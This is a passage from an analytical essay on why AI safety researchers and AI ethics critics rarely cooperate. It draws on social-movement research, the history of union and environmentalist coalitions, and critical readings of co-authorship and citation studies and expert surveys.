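Competition between groups also depends on where their money comes from. People who give to one cause often give to another, so one group's gain need not be another's loss. Money from a few large institutional funders is closer to a fixed sum. When New York's tenants' movement began to receive more institutional money, it gained more organisations and more rivalry. Zald and McCarthy argue that groups shut out of such funding attack the legitimacy of the groups that get it. The critics' complaints about Coefficient Giving's grants and the congressional fellowships sound a lot like such attacks.

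But the two AI groups draw mostly on different funders. The $336 million for alignment research came from Coefficient Giving, whose main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics rely more on older American foundations such as Ford and MacArthur, which helped to start DAIR. Both are also among the ten foundations behind Humanity AI, which in October 2025 promised $500 million over five years. The two sums aren't comparable, because the first counts past grants to a single line of research and the second is a pledge that also covers areas such as education and culture. Still, with this much money coming from separate sources, it seems unlikely that most grants to safety researchers would otherwise have gone to critics, so competition for grants probably explains little of the quarrel.

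The gap in resources may soon widen. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects many employees of the leading AI companies to become very rich when those companies go public, and to spend some of the money on AI politics. Only a handful of safety organisations in Washington can use it. He warns that money flowing "too narrowly and visibly" will provoke opponents and raise suspicion, which resembles Zald and McCarthy's prediction about publicly known institutional funding. Leicht has a stake in the question, since he wants donors to support a wider range of safety groups and admits he liked a bill the existing ones opposed.

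A large funding gap would make an alliance riskier for the poorer partner. Van Dyke and Amos describe how the Ogoni people of Nigeria won support from Greenpeace, the Sierra Club and Amnesty International by stressing pollution and economic exploitation and playing down their main goal, indigenous rights and autonomy. A small institute that audits hiring software could come under similar pressure to play down its main goal if a rich safety organisation paid for the joint campaign.

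Competition for attention is a better explanation than competition for grants, because both groups need the same journalists and lawmakers. Zald and McCarthy argue that officials prefer to deal with the groups that demand less, and that the groups they ignore then accuse the favoured ones of selling out. The anger over press coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic fits the claim about ignored groups. The claim about officials' preferences fits badly, because lawmakers crowded into Nate Soares's meeting even though MIRI's demands are far more drastic than Gebru's.

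Competing groups can specialise and help each other instead of fighting. *Competition and Resource Partitioning in Three Social Movement Industries*, a study of peace, women's and environmental organisations in the *American Journal of Sociology*, found that competing groups specialise more in their goals and tactics. During the Freedom Rides against segregated buses in the American South, the NAACP provided legal defence for arrested members of CORE, another organisation. Safety researchers and critics could divide the work in a similar way, with one group testing whether a model resists shutdown and the other documenting who its errors harm.

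Van Dyke and Amos report that organisations with broad goals join coalitions more often than specialised ones. Organisations with professional leaders and a clear division of labour also join more often, because they can send someone to the meetings. Van Dyke and Amos cite Hathaway and Meyer's 1993 research on peace lobbying among the evidence that joint work can use up members' resources and increase competition between them, and also as evidence that threats and plentiful resources encourage groups to cooperate.

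### Trust and the cost of desertion

Even groups that want the same thing and have money to spare may decide not to work together. Levi and Murphy (2006), in *Coalitions of Contention*, compared successful and failed attempts to build coalitions for the 1999 protests in Seattle against the World Trade Organization (WTO). They found that groups needed common interests and a common way of describing the issue, but that these were not enough. Each organisation's representatives also had to expect a benefit from pooling resources, and had to convince the others that they would keep their promises and settle the inevitable disputes.

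An illustrative example, with invented numbers, makes the problem clearer. A group that campaigns alone gets a payoff of *a*. If it joins a partner and the partner stays, they win together and the group gets *b*, which is larger. If the partner deserts, the group gets *s*, which is less than *a*, because it has spent money and annoyed its own supporters for nothing. Let *p* be the chance that the partner stays. Joining then pays on average *pb* + (1 − *p*)*s*, which is more than *a* only if

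*p* > (*a* − *s*)/(*b* − *s*).

If working alone is worth *a* = 2 to a group, a joint victory *b* = 6, and being deserted by its partner *s* = −2, the group should join only when the chance that its partner will stay is at least 4/8, or 0.5. If desertion does more harm, so that *s* = −6, this threshold rises to 8/12, or about 0.67. A group that thinks its partner has a 60 per cent chance of staying should join in the first case but not in the second, although the joint victory is worth the same in both. If both groups reason like this, neither joins, and neither finds out whether the other would have stayed. Mistrust can therefore block cooperation even when both would gain from it.

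New money can raise the threshold too. If a group can now achieve 4 alone instead of 2, while *b* stays at 6 and *s* at −2, it must be 75 per cent confident that its partner will cooperate. But the money might also make a joint victory bigger, and groups with plenty of resources can recover more easily from a failed experiment.

A draft federal bill described by Leicht shows what desertion could look like in AI policy. It offers stronger rules for the most advanced AI in exchange for overriding many state laws on AI development. A safety organisation that accepted this trade would gain on its main issue, but any partner that depended on the state laws would be worse off. Prominent safety organisations rejected the draft, and Leicht says that most of their allies, who include unions and child-safety groups, would never have accepted it. Critics could count the refusal in the safety groups'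 favour, but Leicht also thinks the groups expected a better offer later, so it doesn't prove that they would turn down a good deal out of loyalty.

People's estimates of *p* may also be too low. In *The Devil Shift*, Sabatier, Hunter and McLaughlin (1987) argued that people in political conflicts see their opponents as stronger and more "evil" than they really are. They tested parts of this idea in a survey of 200 people involved in land-use and water policy at Lake Tahoe, where environmental conflict had been intense since the mid-1960s. Someone subject to the devil shift would expect a partner from the other side to desert, and to do a lot of damage by deserting.

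Sabatier and his co-authors acknowledge that earlier research on how people judge their opponents' strength had mixed results. One study found that Washington lobbyists generally thought themselves more successful than their opponents, yet named their most recent opponent when asked who was the most successful lobbyist. In another, environmentalists and commercial users of public land each believed that the other side had captured the agencies in charge, so at least one side was wrong.

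*Misperceptions in Intergroup Conflict*, a pair of studies on abortion and party politics, found that partisans exaggerate how much they disagree with the other side. They exaggerated more about values central to their own ideology than about values central to the other side's. If this carries over to AI, critics will most underestimate how much safety researchers care about discrimination, and safety researchers will most underestimate how much critics care about catastrophe.

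Some of what the two groups say about each other looks like a devil shift. Critics who suspect that people raise the alarm about extinction as a deliberate tactic are attributing malice where fear is a simpler explanation. Their picture of a powerful safety lobby is also hard to reconcile with Soares's long struggle to get lawmakers to listen. But a harsh opinion is a devil shift only if it is wrong, and the critics are right that the congressional fellowships exist and that people from the safety movement helped to found the leading AI companies. Safety researchers who attribute every complaint to bias would be making the same kind of mistake, since they would be explaining their opponents' views instead of answering them.

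### Unions and environmentalists in the United States

American labour unions and environmental organisations are a good comparison because they too share some aims and conflict on others. Obach's *Labor and the Environmental Movement* (2004) begins with Fulton County in rural New York, where leather tanneries were polluting the land and a river. Sandy Fonda led a small environmental group, the Rainbow Alliance, and Bill Towne was an official of the garment workers' union.

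In the early 1980s the county had to close landfills contaminated by the tanneries, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars. The owners told their workers that the tanneries could not pay and would have to shut down. Towne doubted the more extreme claims, but he wanted to protect his members' jobs, and the union formed an alliance with the owners and the local Chamber of Commerce. A second dispute was about how clean the river had to be. The union and the owners agreed in private that the tanneries could meet the stricter standard later, but publicly resisted it. When Fonda went to a press conference on the subject, Towne slammed the door in her face.

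Activists from a state network of unions and environmentalists, who knew both Fonda and Towne, kept urging them to talk. The two refused at first, but in 1989 they agreed to appear at a workshop, where each took hard questions from the other's side. A year later, by coincidence, both became trustees of the same community college. They took the same side in disputes about its funding and began to trust each other. Their organisations then campaigned together against the North American Free Trade Agreement.

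In the mid-1990s the state again proposed the stricter river standard, and the owners again threatened job losses. This time the union sided with the environmentalists. At a public hearing Towne read out the owners' statements from ten years earlier about accepting the standard later. Afterwards workers reported violations at the plants to the union, which passed the information to the Rainbow Alliance. The Alliance gave the union technical help.

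Fonda and Towne did not have to agree about everything before they started. They first worked together on something unrelated to the tanneries, and the owners' threats had become less convincing by the time the main dispute returned. Obach chose this success story to open his book, so it doesn't show how often such efforts work.

The best-known national alliance appeared at the Seattle protests. The press called it "Teamsters and Turtles", after the truckers' union and the environmentalists' sea turtles. Both sides had reasons to oppose trade rules that could weaken protection for workers and nature. Brecher describes significant tensions beforehand, rooted in policy differences and long-standing distrust, but the coalition avoided a split and showed no visible disunity at its huge rally. Levi and Murphy attribute this kind of outcome to credible commitments as well as common interests.

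The alliance did not hold on every issue. Within a few years, Obach reports, the Teamsters broke with environmentalists over oil drilling in an Alaskan wildlife refuge because the drilling promised jobs. The car workers' union opposed stricter fuel-economy standards, which it feared would eliminate jobs. Obach found a threat to jobs in virtually every conflict between the two movements. Some unions also split with environmentalists over the Keystone XL pipeline, which was to carry oil from Canadian tar sands to the Gulf of Mexico. Loomis notes in *Why labor and environmental movements split* that the Laborers' union and other building unions supported the pipeline for the jobs, while environmentalists opposed it because of the climate.

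By then the two movements had built more permanent coalitions. The Apollo Alliance began in 2001, according to The Nation's *Unions and Environmentalists*, and promoted investment in clean energy as a way to create jobs. In 2006 the United Steelworkers and the Sierra Club founded the BlueGreen Alliance, which later absorbed the Apollo Alliance. The BlueGreen Alliance survived when the Laborers left in 2012 over Keystone, which suggests that a standing coalition can lose a member over one issue without collapsing.

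Other results lasted as well. Ten years after Seattle, a writer who worked with the Teamsters claimed in *The Nation* ("Labor's Legacy") that politicians no longer treated labour and the environment as matters for "side agreements" to a trade deal. He admitted that the coalition had lost fights over trade with Central America and China. Smaller coalitions were less durable. Van Dyke and Amos describe a labour and environment network in Wisconsin that relied on unions for staff and communications. It collapsed after ten years, when those resources declined and members found it harder to manage their differences and communication failures.

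*Blue-Green Coalitions* proposes that groups concerned with environmental justice and health are better suited to long-term alliances with labour than groups that mainly protect habitats. A plant worker and a neighbour who both breathe the plant's fumes have the same complaint. A similar approach in AI would start with people who already worry about the same event for different reasons, such as critics of military AI and safety researchers who both fear a failure in nuclear operations.

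### Class, culture and dependence on an employer

Rose, in *Coalitions across the Class Divide*, puts more weight on the cultural distance between working-class and middle-class movements, and on activists who learn to bridge it. *Solidarity Sometimes*, The American Prospect's review of the book, opens with an attack in May 1970 by hundreds of construction workers on anti-war demonstrators on Wall Street, encouraged by labour officials with links to the Nixon administration. Obach argues that legal and structural constraints explain why the organisations behave differently better than class culture does. American unions, for example, have a legal duty to represent the workers they bargain for, while an environmental group has no such duty towards people who might lose their jobs. Fulton County fits his view fairly well, because the union there changed sides even though nobody's class had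 changed.

Class in Rose's sense can't explain much of the quarrel about AI, because most prominent people in both groups are highly educated professionals. Obach's constraints are more relevant. Like the tannery workers, a safety researcher at OpenAI or Anthropic depends on the employer that a joint campaign would probably target. Gebru was in the same position at Google until she lost her job. If dependence on an employer is an important obstacle, critics should find it easier to work with safety researchers at universities or at MIRI than with those at AI companies.

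Differences in organisational culture still matter. Van Dyke and Amos report that many American women's organisations in the early 1970s failed to form coalitions across racial lines, although their goals were broadly similar. These organisations widely believed that people should campaign only where their own interests were directly at stake, not on behalf of others. Critics who want the people AI harms to lead the response hold a milder version of this belief. It fits badly with a safety movement in which some people claim to act for everyone alive or for future generations.

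Van Dyke and Amos conclude that loose alliances need less common ideology than close ones. In the late nineteenth century, three American groups campaigned against adulterated food for different reasons. Western farmers blamed big business in the East, temperance campaigners thought impure food led to drinking, and the National Consumers' League appealed to women's role in protecting the household. These different reasons broadened the coalition, an early case of what legal scholars call incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do but not on why. A formal anti-war coalition in the Netherlands, by contrast, had trouble mobilising people because its members disagreed about strategy and how to present the issue. Safety researchers and critics could therefore sign a joint letter without the level of agreement they would need to run an organisation together.

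### Shared threats and people with ties to both sides

Groups sometimes put aside large differences when something threatens them all. Zald and McCarthy recount that when the University of California at Berkeley restricted political organising on campus in 1964, Republican clubs joined a wide range of left-wing groups in a United Front because all of them stood to lose their base. Van Dyke and Amos give the example of AIDS and the rise of the Christian Right, which led gay men and lesbians to work together more than ever before.

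AI safety researchers and critics of the technology industry are hard to unite against the threat from AI because they disagree about what it is. A warning about superintelligence will not unite them if the critics think superintelligence is a fantasy. A political threat is easier for both groups to recognise. According to Leicht, a proposal to suspend state AI laws brought safety organisations into an extremely broad alliance with unions, child-safety groups and populists. Even groups that disagree about AI can see that neither will get a state law passed if the federal government forbids it.

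Alliances formed against a shared threat tend to weaken once the threat passes. An American anti-war coalition dissolved after the Democrats won the White House, because many of its members had seen Republican leadership as the problem. Torres thinks safety researchers will want a slowdown only until alignment is solved. A critic who agrees could still join them in a campaign for one law, but would be unwise to rely on them beyond that campaign.

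An alliance can also end when its members' priorities change. Feminists for Life, which opposes abortion, used to work with the National Organization for Women on equal rights and domestic violence. After *Roe v. Wade* made abortion a central issue for feminists, the group had increasing difficulty finding partners.

Van Dyke and Amos emphasise bridge builders, people with ties to more than one group. Past collaborations and the connections of five activists explain which organisations joined Win Without War, a coalition against the Iraq war. When day-care workers went on strike in Berlin, feminist organisations never joined them because they were busy with other issues and had nobody among them to make the strikers' case. In the AI dispute, Heidy Khlaaf and Yoshua Bengio are among the people who could act as bridge builders.

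Ties and cooperation usually go together, but it is hard to tell which comes first, since people who already want to cooperate are more likely to seek each other out. Fulton County is unusually informative because Fonda and Towne did not choose to sit on the same college board and had at first refused even to meet. Sharing ordinary work with an opponent seems to have changed their minds, at least in this case.

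## What publication records show about the separation

Publication records should show whether AI safety and AI ethics researchers often write together or discuss each other's arguments. Two studies have examined these records, one by mapping co-authorship and the other by scoring papers' statements about the opposite field. Both cover only academic research, so they leave out the journalists and campaigners among the technology critics.

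### From 102,329 papers to 6,442

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences are general AI conferences such as NeurIPS, five focus on natural language processing, and three specialise in ethics or in secure and trustworthy systems. The study came out as a preprint in December 2025 and was published in July 2026 in the conference proceedings of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which wants to bring the two fields together.

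To find the relevant papers, Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking" and "existential risk", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias" and "worker surveillance". At least one keyword appeared in 11,831 papers, but many of these were irrelevant. In a trial on 225 papers sorted by hand, the safety list found 91 per cent of the safety papers but had a false-positive rate of 41 per cent. The ethics list found 80 per cent and had a false-positive rate of 56 per cent. Roytburg and Miller therefore used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to check from each remaining paper's title and abstract whether its main topic was safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

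Each paper then got a score, the share of its keywords that were safety keywords. Papers scoring 1 counted as purely safety, those scoring 0 as purely ethics, and the rest as mixed. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 mixed ones. Authors got scores in the same way, based on all their papers.

The study uses "safety" broadly. Its instructions to the language model give an example of a safety paper, which is one that presents a new method for making language models less likely to produce harmful content. Many people work on such methods without any view about extinction, so the study's safety authors are a much broader group than the people who fear a loss of control.

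### What 83.1 per cent means

The main network contains the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and a tie joins any two who have written together. Roytburg and Miller measured its homophily, the share of ties that join authors in the same field, at 83.1 per cent.

But many ties would stay within a field even if authors chose their partners blindly. The network has 1,233 purely safety authors and 1,003 purely ethics authors. If these 2,236 people paired up at random, the share of ties within a group would be about

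(1,233/2,236)² + (1,003/2,236)² = 0.304 + 0.201 = 0.505.

The right baseline for the observed 83 is therefore about 50, the figure expected from random mixing, rather than zero. The observed figure lies roughly two-thirds of the way from random mixing to complete separation, which is still a strong preference for one's own field.

This calculation leaves out the other 2,328 authors, 51 per cent of the network, whose papers contain both kinds of keyword. The published version doesn't explain how they enter the 83.1 per cent, but they must be included, because homophily among pure authors alone would be 100 per cent. Under the study's definitions, a purely safety author and a purely ethics author can never share a paper, since it would count towards both authors' scores and make at least one of them mixed.

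Of the ties that involve a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent join two safety researchers, and of those that involve an ethics researcher, 68.2 per cent join two ethics researchers. These rates produce an overall figure of 83.1 per cent if every tie joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each. So Roytburg and Miller probably assigned each mixed author to the side that author leaned towards, or did this for most of them and dropped the rest. Either way, some authors on each side have also published on the other side's subject.

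Half of the people who publish repeatedly in these fields have used the vocabulary of both, which suggests that the two communities are not sealed off from each other. However, the test for counting as mixed is easy to meet. "Jailbreaking", meaning getting a model to ignore its safeguards, is a safety keyword and "hate speech" is an ethics keyword, so a language researcher with one paper on each counts as mixed even if they have never met anyone from either camp.

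A more serious problem is that the labels come from the same papers as the ties. Suppose every researcher writes three papers, one of them with a particular partner, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. Each researcher is labeled with the field of at least two of their three papers. If the joint paper is about safety, each partner has a 3/4 chance of a safety label, because only two ethics papers would outweigh it. The partners then get the same label with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 0.625, so homophily is well above one half even though nobody chose a partner by field.

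Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among the authors 1,000 times. Shuffling can't correct for a shared paper's influence on its authors' labels, because it removes that influence too. A better test would label each author in a pair using only papers written without the other.

Big teams distort the figure too. A paper with five authors creates ten ties and a paper with twenty creates 190, so a few large projects within one field can raise homophily a good deal. These effects probably explain some of the gap between 50 and 83 per cent, but they seem unlikely to explain all of it.

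The best-connected authors account for much of the collaboration between the two groups. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 authors with the most co-authors, homophily rose to 90.7 per cent. This fits the research on bridge builders in coalitions.

### Chains of co-authors

The study also counted how many steps separate two authors. Co-authors are one step apart, and two people who have each written with the same third person are two steps apart. A chain of at most five steps connects 16.9 per cent of the possible pairs of one safety author and one ethics author. With randomly assigned labels, Roytburg and Miller would expect 21.5 per cent. (By coincidence, 16.9 per cent is also the share of direct ties that cross between the fields.)

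The figures in the preprint's appendix make this gap less striking. Within safety, 23.6 per cent of pairs of authors are within five steps of each other, compared with 15.0 per cent within ethics. An ethics author is therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety author than of another ethics author. At seven steps, the rate is 33.8 per cent across the fields and averages 34.8 per cent within them, a difference that chance could explain.

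The 21.5 per cent figure is also hard to reproduce. When labels are shuffled at random, every pair is equally likely to count as a cross-field pair, so the expected rate should equal the average over all pairs. That average is about 18.6 per cent, based on the three rates in the appendix and the numbers of purely safety and purely ethics authors. The shuffle could give a higher figure if it included mixed authors and they were better connected than the rest. The actual cross-field rate is less than two percentage points below 18.6 per cent, compared with nearly five below 21.5 per cent.

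The abstract also emphasises how few people hold the two fields together. The top 1 per cent of authors lie on 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains between safety and ethics. But with shuffled labels the same measure is already 52.9 per cent. Most of this concentration exists because a few prolific people have very many co-authors, and it would appear between almost any two groups in the same network. For the top 5 per cent of authors, the figures are 88.1 per cent and 86.4 per cent. (The abstract describes these as 5 per cent of papers, while the results table counts authors.)

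After 100 of the best-connected authors are removed, no chains between the fields pass through the top 1 per cent of bridge authors. The same is true in the networks with shuffled labels. Chains between the fields still exist at that point, and the top 5 per cent lie on 81.8 per cent of them. The newsletter writer bradleclerc therefore overstates the result when he or she reports, in *Closing the Gap*, that connectivity between the communities drops to zero without the top 1 per cent.

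### Different conferences

People mostly find co-authors among people they meet, and safety and ethics researchers go to different conferences. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of how research on racial harm has fared as AI safety has grown, found that 97.1 per cent of safety papers appeared at mainstream AI venues. Only 63 safety papers appeared at the three specialist ethics venues.

Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of all accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. They overtook ethics papers, whose share stayed between 5 and 7 per cent. Papers about race remained mostly at the ethics venues. *Whose Safety?* counted 30 of them among 3,307 papers on safety or ethics at the four machine-learning conferences that carry most of the safety research. A safety researcher who attends only those conferences will rarely come across the work that matters most to critics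 such as Gebru, even without any hostility towards it.

### Four ways to treat the other field

Co-authorship data don't show what people write about each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) studied this directly in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, using 3,555 papers, about half from each field. The safety papers in their sample include work from organisations such as MIRI, Redwood Research, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

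Each paper received two scores from 1 to 4, one for engagement and one for integration. Engagement measures how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions. A paper scores 1 if it never mentions the other field, 2 if it cites it in passing, 3 if the other field's positions are a major thread, and 4 if they are the main topic. Integration measures how far a paper brings the two fields' concerns together. A paper that stays within its own field, or treats the other only as an opponent, scores 1. To score 3, it must argue that the concerns are connected, and to score 4, it must build something that serves both fields, such as a joint method.

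Scores of 3 and 4 count as high. The two scales together give four modes of engagement. Another paper on the two fields, *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), has since used these modes.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 26 (1.48%) | 6 (0.34%) | 32 |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low | high | 24 (1.36%) | 48 (2.71%) | 72 |
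| Critical bridging | high | high | 21 (1.19%) | 38 (2.14%) | 59 |
| Disengagement | low | low | 1,691 (96.0%) | 1,682 (94.8%) | 3,373 |

The total is 3,536 because 19 papers had no full text online. Disengagement accounts for 95.4 per cent of them.

A confrontational paper might make the distraction argument, as Gebru and Torres do in "The TESCREAL Bundle". A coexisting paper covers the other field's concerns alongside its own but doesn't discuss that field's arguments. Bridging papers cover both fields' concerns and also discuss the other field's arguments. Some apply a safety method, such as training a model on human preferences, to a question from ethics, such as whose values the model should follow.

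### How far to trust the scores

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, to score the papers. To check its scores, they scored 272 papers themselves: the 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, and 100 chosen at random from the disengaged group.

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by luck. If two scorers agree on a share *A* of the papers and would agree on a share *C* by chance, then

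kappa = (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. At first it was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if the reasons convinced them. Kappa then rose to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration.

The later figures are not independent evidence that the model scores well. A person who has just read a fluent argument for a score is more likely to accept it, whether or not it is right. The procedure may well have corrected real oversights by the human scorers, but nothing in the two kappa values separates those from cases of persuasion. The earlier figures are the better guide to reliability, and on the usual scale they count as moderate and fair. (Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 for the two people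 who checked their filter. But those two agreed on 111 of 120 papers, which is exactly 92.5 per cent, so the figure seems to be plain agreement with no correction for chance.)

The unreliable scores affect the small groups much more than the large one. Even if none of the 100 randomly sampled disengaged papers turned out to be in the wrong group, the error rate could still be up to about 3 per cent, or some 100 of the 3,373 papers. Moving all of those into the rare modes would increase the papers there from 163 to about 264, but disengagement would still cover more than 92 per cent of the total. The finding that most papers ignore the other field is therefore safe, but the comparison between 26 papers and six is less so, although the difference is statistically significant.

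The names of the modes also imply more than the scores measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the other field, but their scores can't detect a refusal. A paper on how to train a model with mislabelled data gets the same low scores as one whose author leaves the critics out on purpose. Likewise, a paper that discusses the other field's positions fairly and at length, but doesn't connect them to its own, would count as radical confrontation.

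### More silence than hostility

Even with these doubts, disengaged papers outnumber confrontational ones by more than 100 to one. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60 per cent of the safety papers never refer to the other field, and most of the rest mention it only in passing.

Open hostility is rare and comes mainly from ethics papers. Among papers that refer to the other field, 5.5 per cent of the ethics papers are confrontational, compared with 0.9 per cent of the safety papers. This agrees with Häggström's impression that calls for the other side to stop talking come mostly from the critics. Safety papers also mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety. These mentions may not satisfy the critics, because a safety paper can list bias among its concerns without citing the people who study it or responding to what they say.

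Papers that do engage with the other field rarely reject its concerns. Another OpenAI model recorded the positions that the 163 papers in the rare modes took on particular risks and remedies. Of the 1,254 positions, 71 per cent were endorsements, 26 per cent were endorsements with conditions and 1.4 per cent were rejections. No person independently checked the model's coding, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

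Differences in topic explain much of the lack of engagement. Of the disengaged papers, 20 per cent deal with making models robust, for example against inputs designed to fool them, but none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational papers do. The fields engage with each other mainly on values and governance. Reward modelling, which trains systems on human preferences, comes up in 25 per cent of bridging papers and 38 per cent of confrontational ones, but only 10 per cent of disengaged ones. Bridging papers tend to use such methods, while a confrontational paper may examine whether conflicting values can be combined into a single target.

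The lack of references between the fields can be harmful, because they study some of the same problems. When a system is used on data that differ from its training data, safety researchers ask how much its performance suffers and ethics researchers ask whether it becomes less fair. Both also worry that benchmarks, the standard tests for models, don't measure what they are supposed to measure. A researcher who never reads the other field may repeat existing work or miss a side effect. For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite earlier research in which methods for reducing toxic language biased a model's predictions against marginalized groups.

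One study finds that half of the repeat authors have used both vocabularies, and the other finds that hardly any papers engage with the other field. Both can be true because a researcher can write about hate speech one year and jailbreaks the next without discussing how the two subjects relate. Even in a single paper, using both sets of keywords seems to be more common than connecting the two fields. In Roytburg and Miller's collection, 9.5 per cent of papers are mixed, while fewer than 5 per cent of those in the other collection fall into the three rare modes.

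Roytburg and Miller conclude that the barriers are more social and institutional than intellectual. Their data can't establish this, because a lack of joint papers could mean that people dislike each other, work in different buildings or study different things. The split between technical and value-laden topics suggests that subject matter explains a good part of the separation. Both studies still recommend closer cooperation through shared venues, tests and research problems.

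The fields show some signs of growing closer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the language of their two collections became more similar over the years, and that the safety papers moved towards the ethics papers more than the reverse. They warn that researchers' use of AI writing tools, which make prose more alike, may explain part of this.

### Whether other specialisms are just as separate

Most researchers write with people in their own specialism, but neither study compares safety and ethics with other pairs of neighbouring fields. Comparing the results with a network whose labels are shuffled tests only whether researchers' fields are related to their choice of co-authors. Chemists and physicists would also appear separated on that test, as would privacy and fairness researchers, who both belong to AI ethics. To show that safety and ethics are unusually far apart, somebody would have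 to repeat the measurement on several such pairs at the same conferences and find that 83.1 per cent is high among them.

There is some evidence of similar divisions inside AI safety. *What holds AI safety together?*, by doctoral students in social science, maps the co-authors of 200 safety papers from 2015 to 2025. The students found that the leading AI companies were "surprisingly insular" and that a few researchers who had worked in several places held the network together. The division between safety and ethics follows much the same pattern, but inside safety there is no dispute about extinction to explain it. The sample is small, and the students chose the papers themselves.

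The result also depends on how a study defines the two fields. *AI safety* (2020), an earlier count of the literature, treated AI ethics, fairness and privacy as parts of AI safety. Under that definition, most of the ties between the two fields would count as ties within a single field.

Conference papers are also poor evidence of how hostile the two communities are, because reviewers discourage insults. Much of the hostility that people complain about appears on social media, and neither study covers social media or forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Aaronson's remark that the two communities despise each other could therefore be accurate even though only 32 of 3,536 papers are confrontational.

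Publication records also leave out policy work. A safety researcher and a critic can sign the same letter or support the same bill without writing a paper together, and two co-authors can lobby for opposite laws. Nor do the records directly show motives. An ethics researcher who never cites work on loss of control may think it is nonsense, think it matters but is someone else's job, or never have read any, and the only way to find out is to ask.

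## What researchers believe, and whether debate changes it

Several researchers have asked people in the field such questions. Some studied the safety community, others surveyed AI researchers in general, and one team organized an eight-week debate between people who disagreed about extinction risk. Technology critics did some of this research but are rarely its subjects, so we learn more about safety researchers from it than about critics.

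### How safety researchers judge their own field

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published a study of the safety community in the journal *First Monday* in 2024. She told Hendrix that the idea came in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was funding causes linked to effective altruism. She wanted to know how the money would affect an already tight-knit group with members in influential places. She and colleagues at Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, studied the group's forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions.

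Ahmed found that the money also reached people who had little interest in the ideas. Some computer science professors accepted grants that freed them from a semester's teaching, without looking into the donor's ideology. Other people wore effective altruism merchandise but told her they didn't agree with all the ideas and just liked the community. So critics who infer a person's beliefs from that person's funders or friends will sometimes be wrong.

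The study describes how ideas spread, but not how many people hold them. It also appeared in a special issue with a critical purpose, for which the editors, Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, gathered papers about power that had struggled to find a publisher. The contributors reviewed one another's work. Metcalf said earlier reviewers had found such papers too negative about the community. Sympathetic reviewers remove the pressure to be less negative, but they may miss weaknesses that a safety researcher would notice.

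Some safety researchers agree that their field is insular. Between March 2023 and February 2024, an interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked 17 safety researchers what mistakes their community had made. Nine said it relied too much on theoretical arguments, mainly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Eight called it too insular. Two of those eight said that many colleagues had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics because they thought extinction "infinitely more important". Others wanted more contact with universities, more respect for the social sciences, or less jargon.

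The interviews also contain some of the critics' other complaints. Five people thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind exist. One of them, Daniel Filan, said that if people worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong". Richard Ngo thought the field put too much effort into gaining money and influence, and that this had made outsiders distrust it. Adam Gleave argued that the two fields mostly want the same things in practice, such as independent audits. He added that stopping a model from saying toxic things is a good test of alignment methods.

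These counts are minimums, because the interviewer didn't raise every topic with everyone. The sample was also far from random, since the interviewer looked for senior people with varied opinions who were easy to reach, and all of them took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available, although many interviewees criticised it. Evan Hubinger defended its theoretical work, saying that researchers once had no capable models to experiment on. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building an intellectual world outside universities, the field avoided academia's problems but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

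### Two blocs or a spread

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed people beyond the safety community. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average rating by occupation for five of the statements.

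| Statement | Share who agree | Academics | Industry | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |
| People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 3.27 | 3.57 | 1.57 |
| AGI is too distant to worry about | 42% | 3.18 | 2.93 | 1.86 |
| People can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | 2.93 | 2.71 | 1.29 |
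| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.29 | 1.86 | 2.14 |

Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews, seeing AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they may not be able to control. People who thought AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think others overstate the risks and that an off switch would be enough.

But this only shows that certain opinions tend to go together. It doesn't show that people form two groups, just as the correlation between height and weight doesn't mean that people come in two sizes. The links can also be weak. Field's diagram joins two opinions if their correlation is at least 0.25, and at that level one opinion accounts for only about 6 per cent (0.25²) of the variation in the other.

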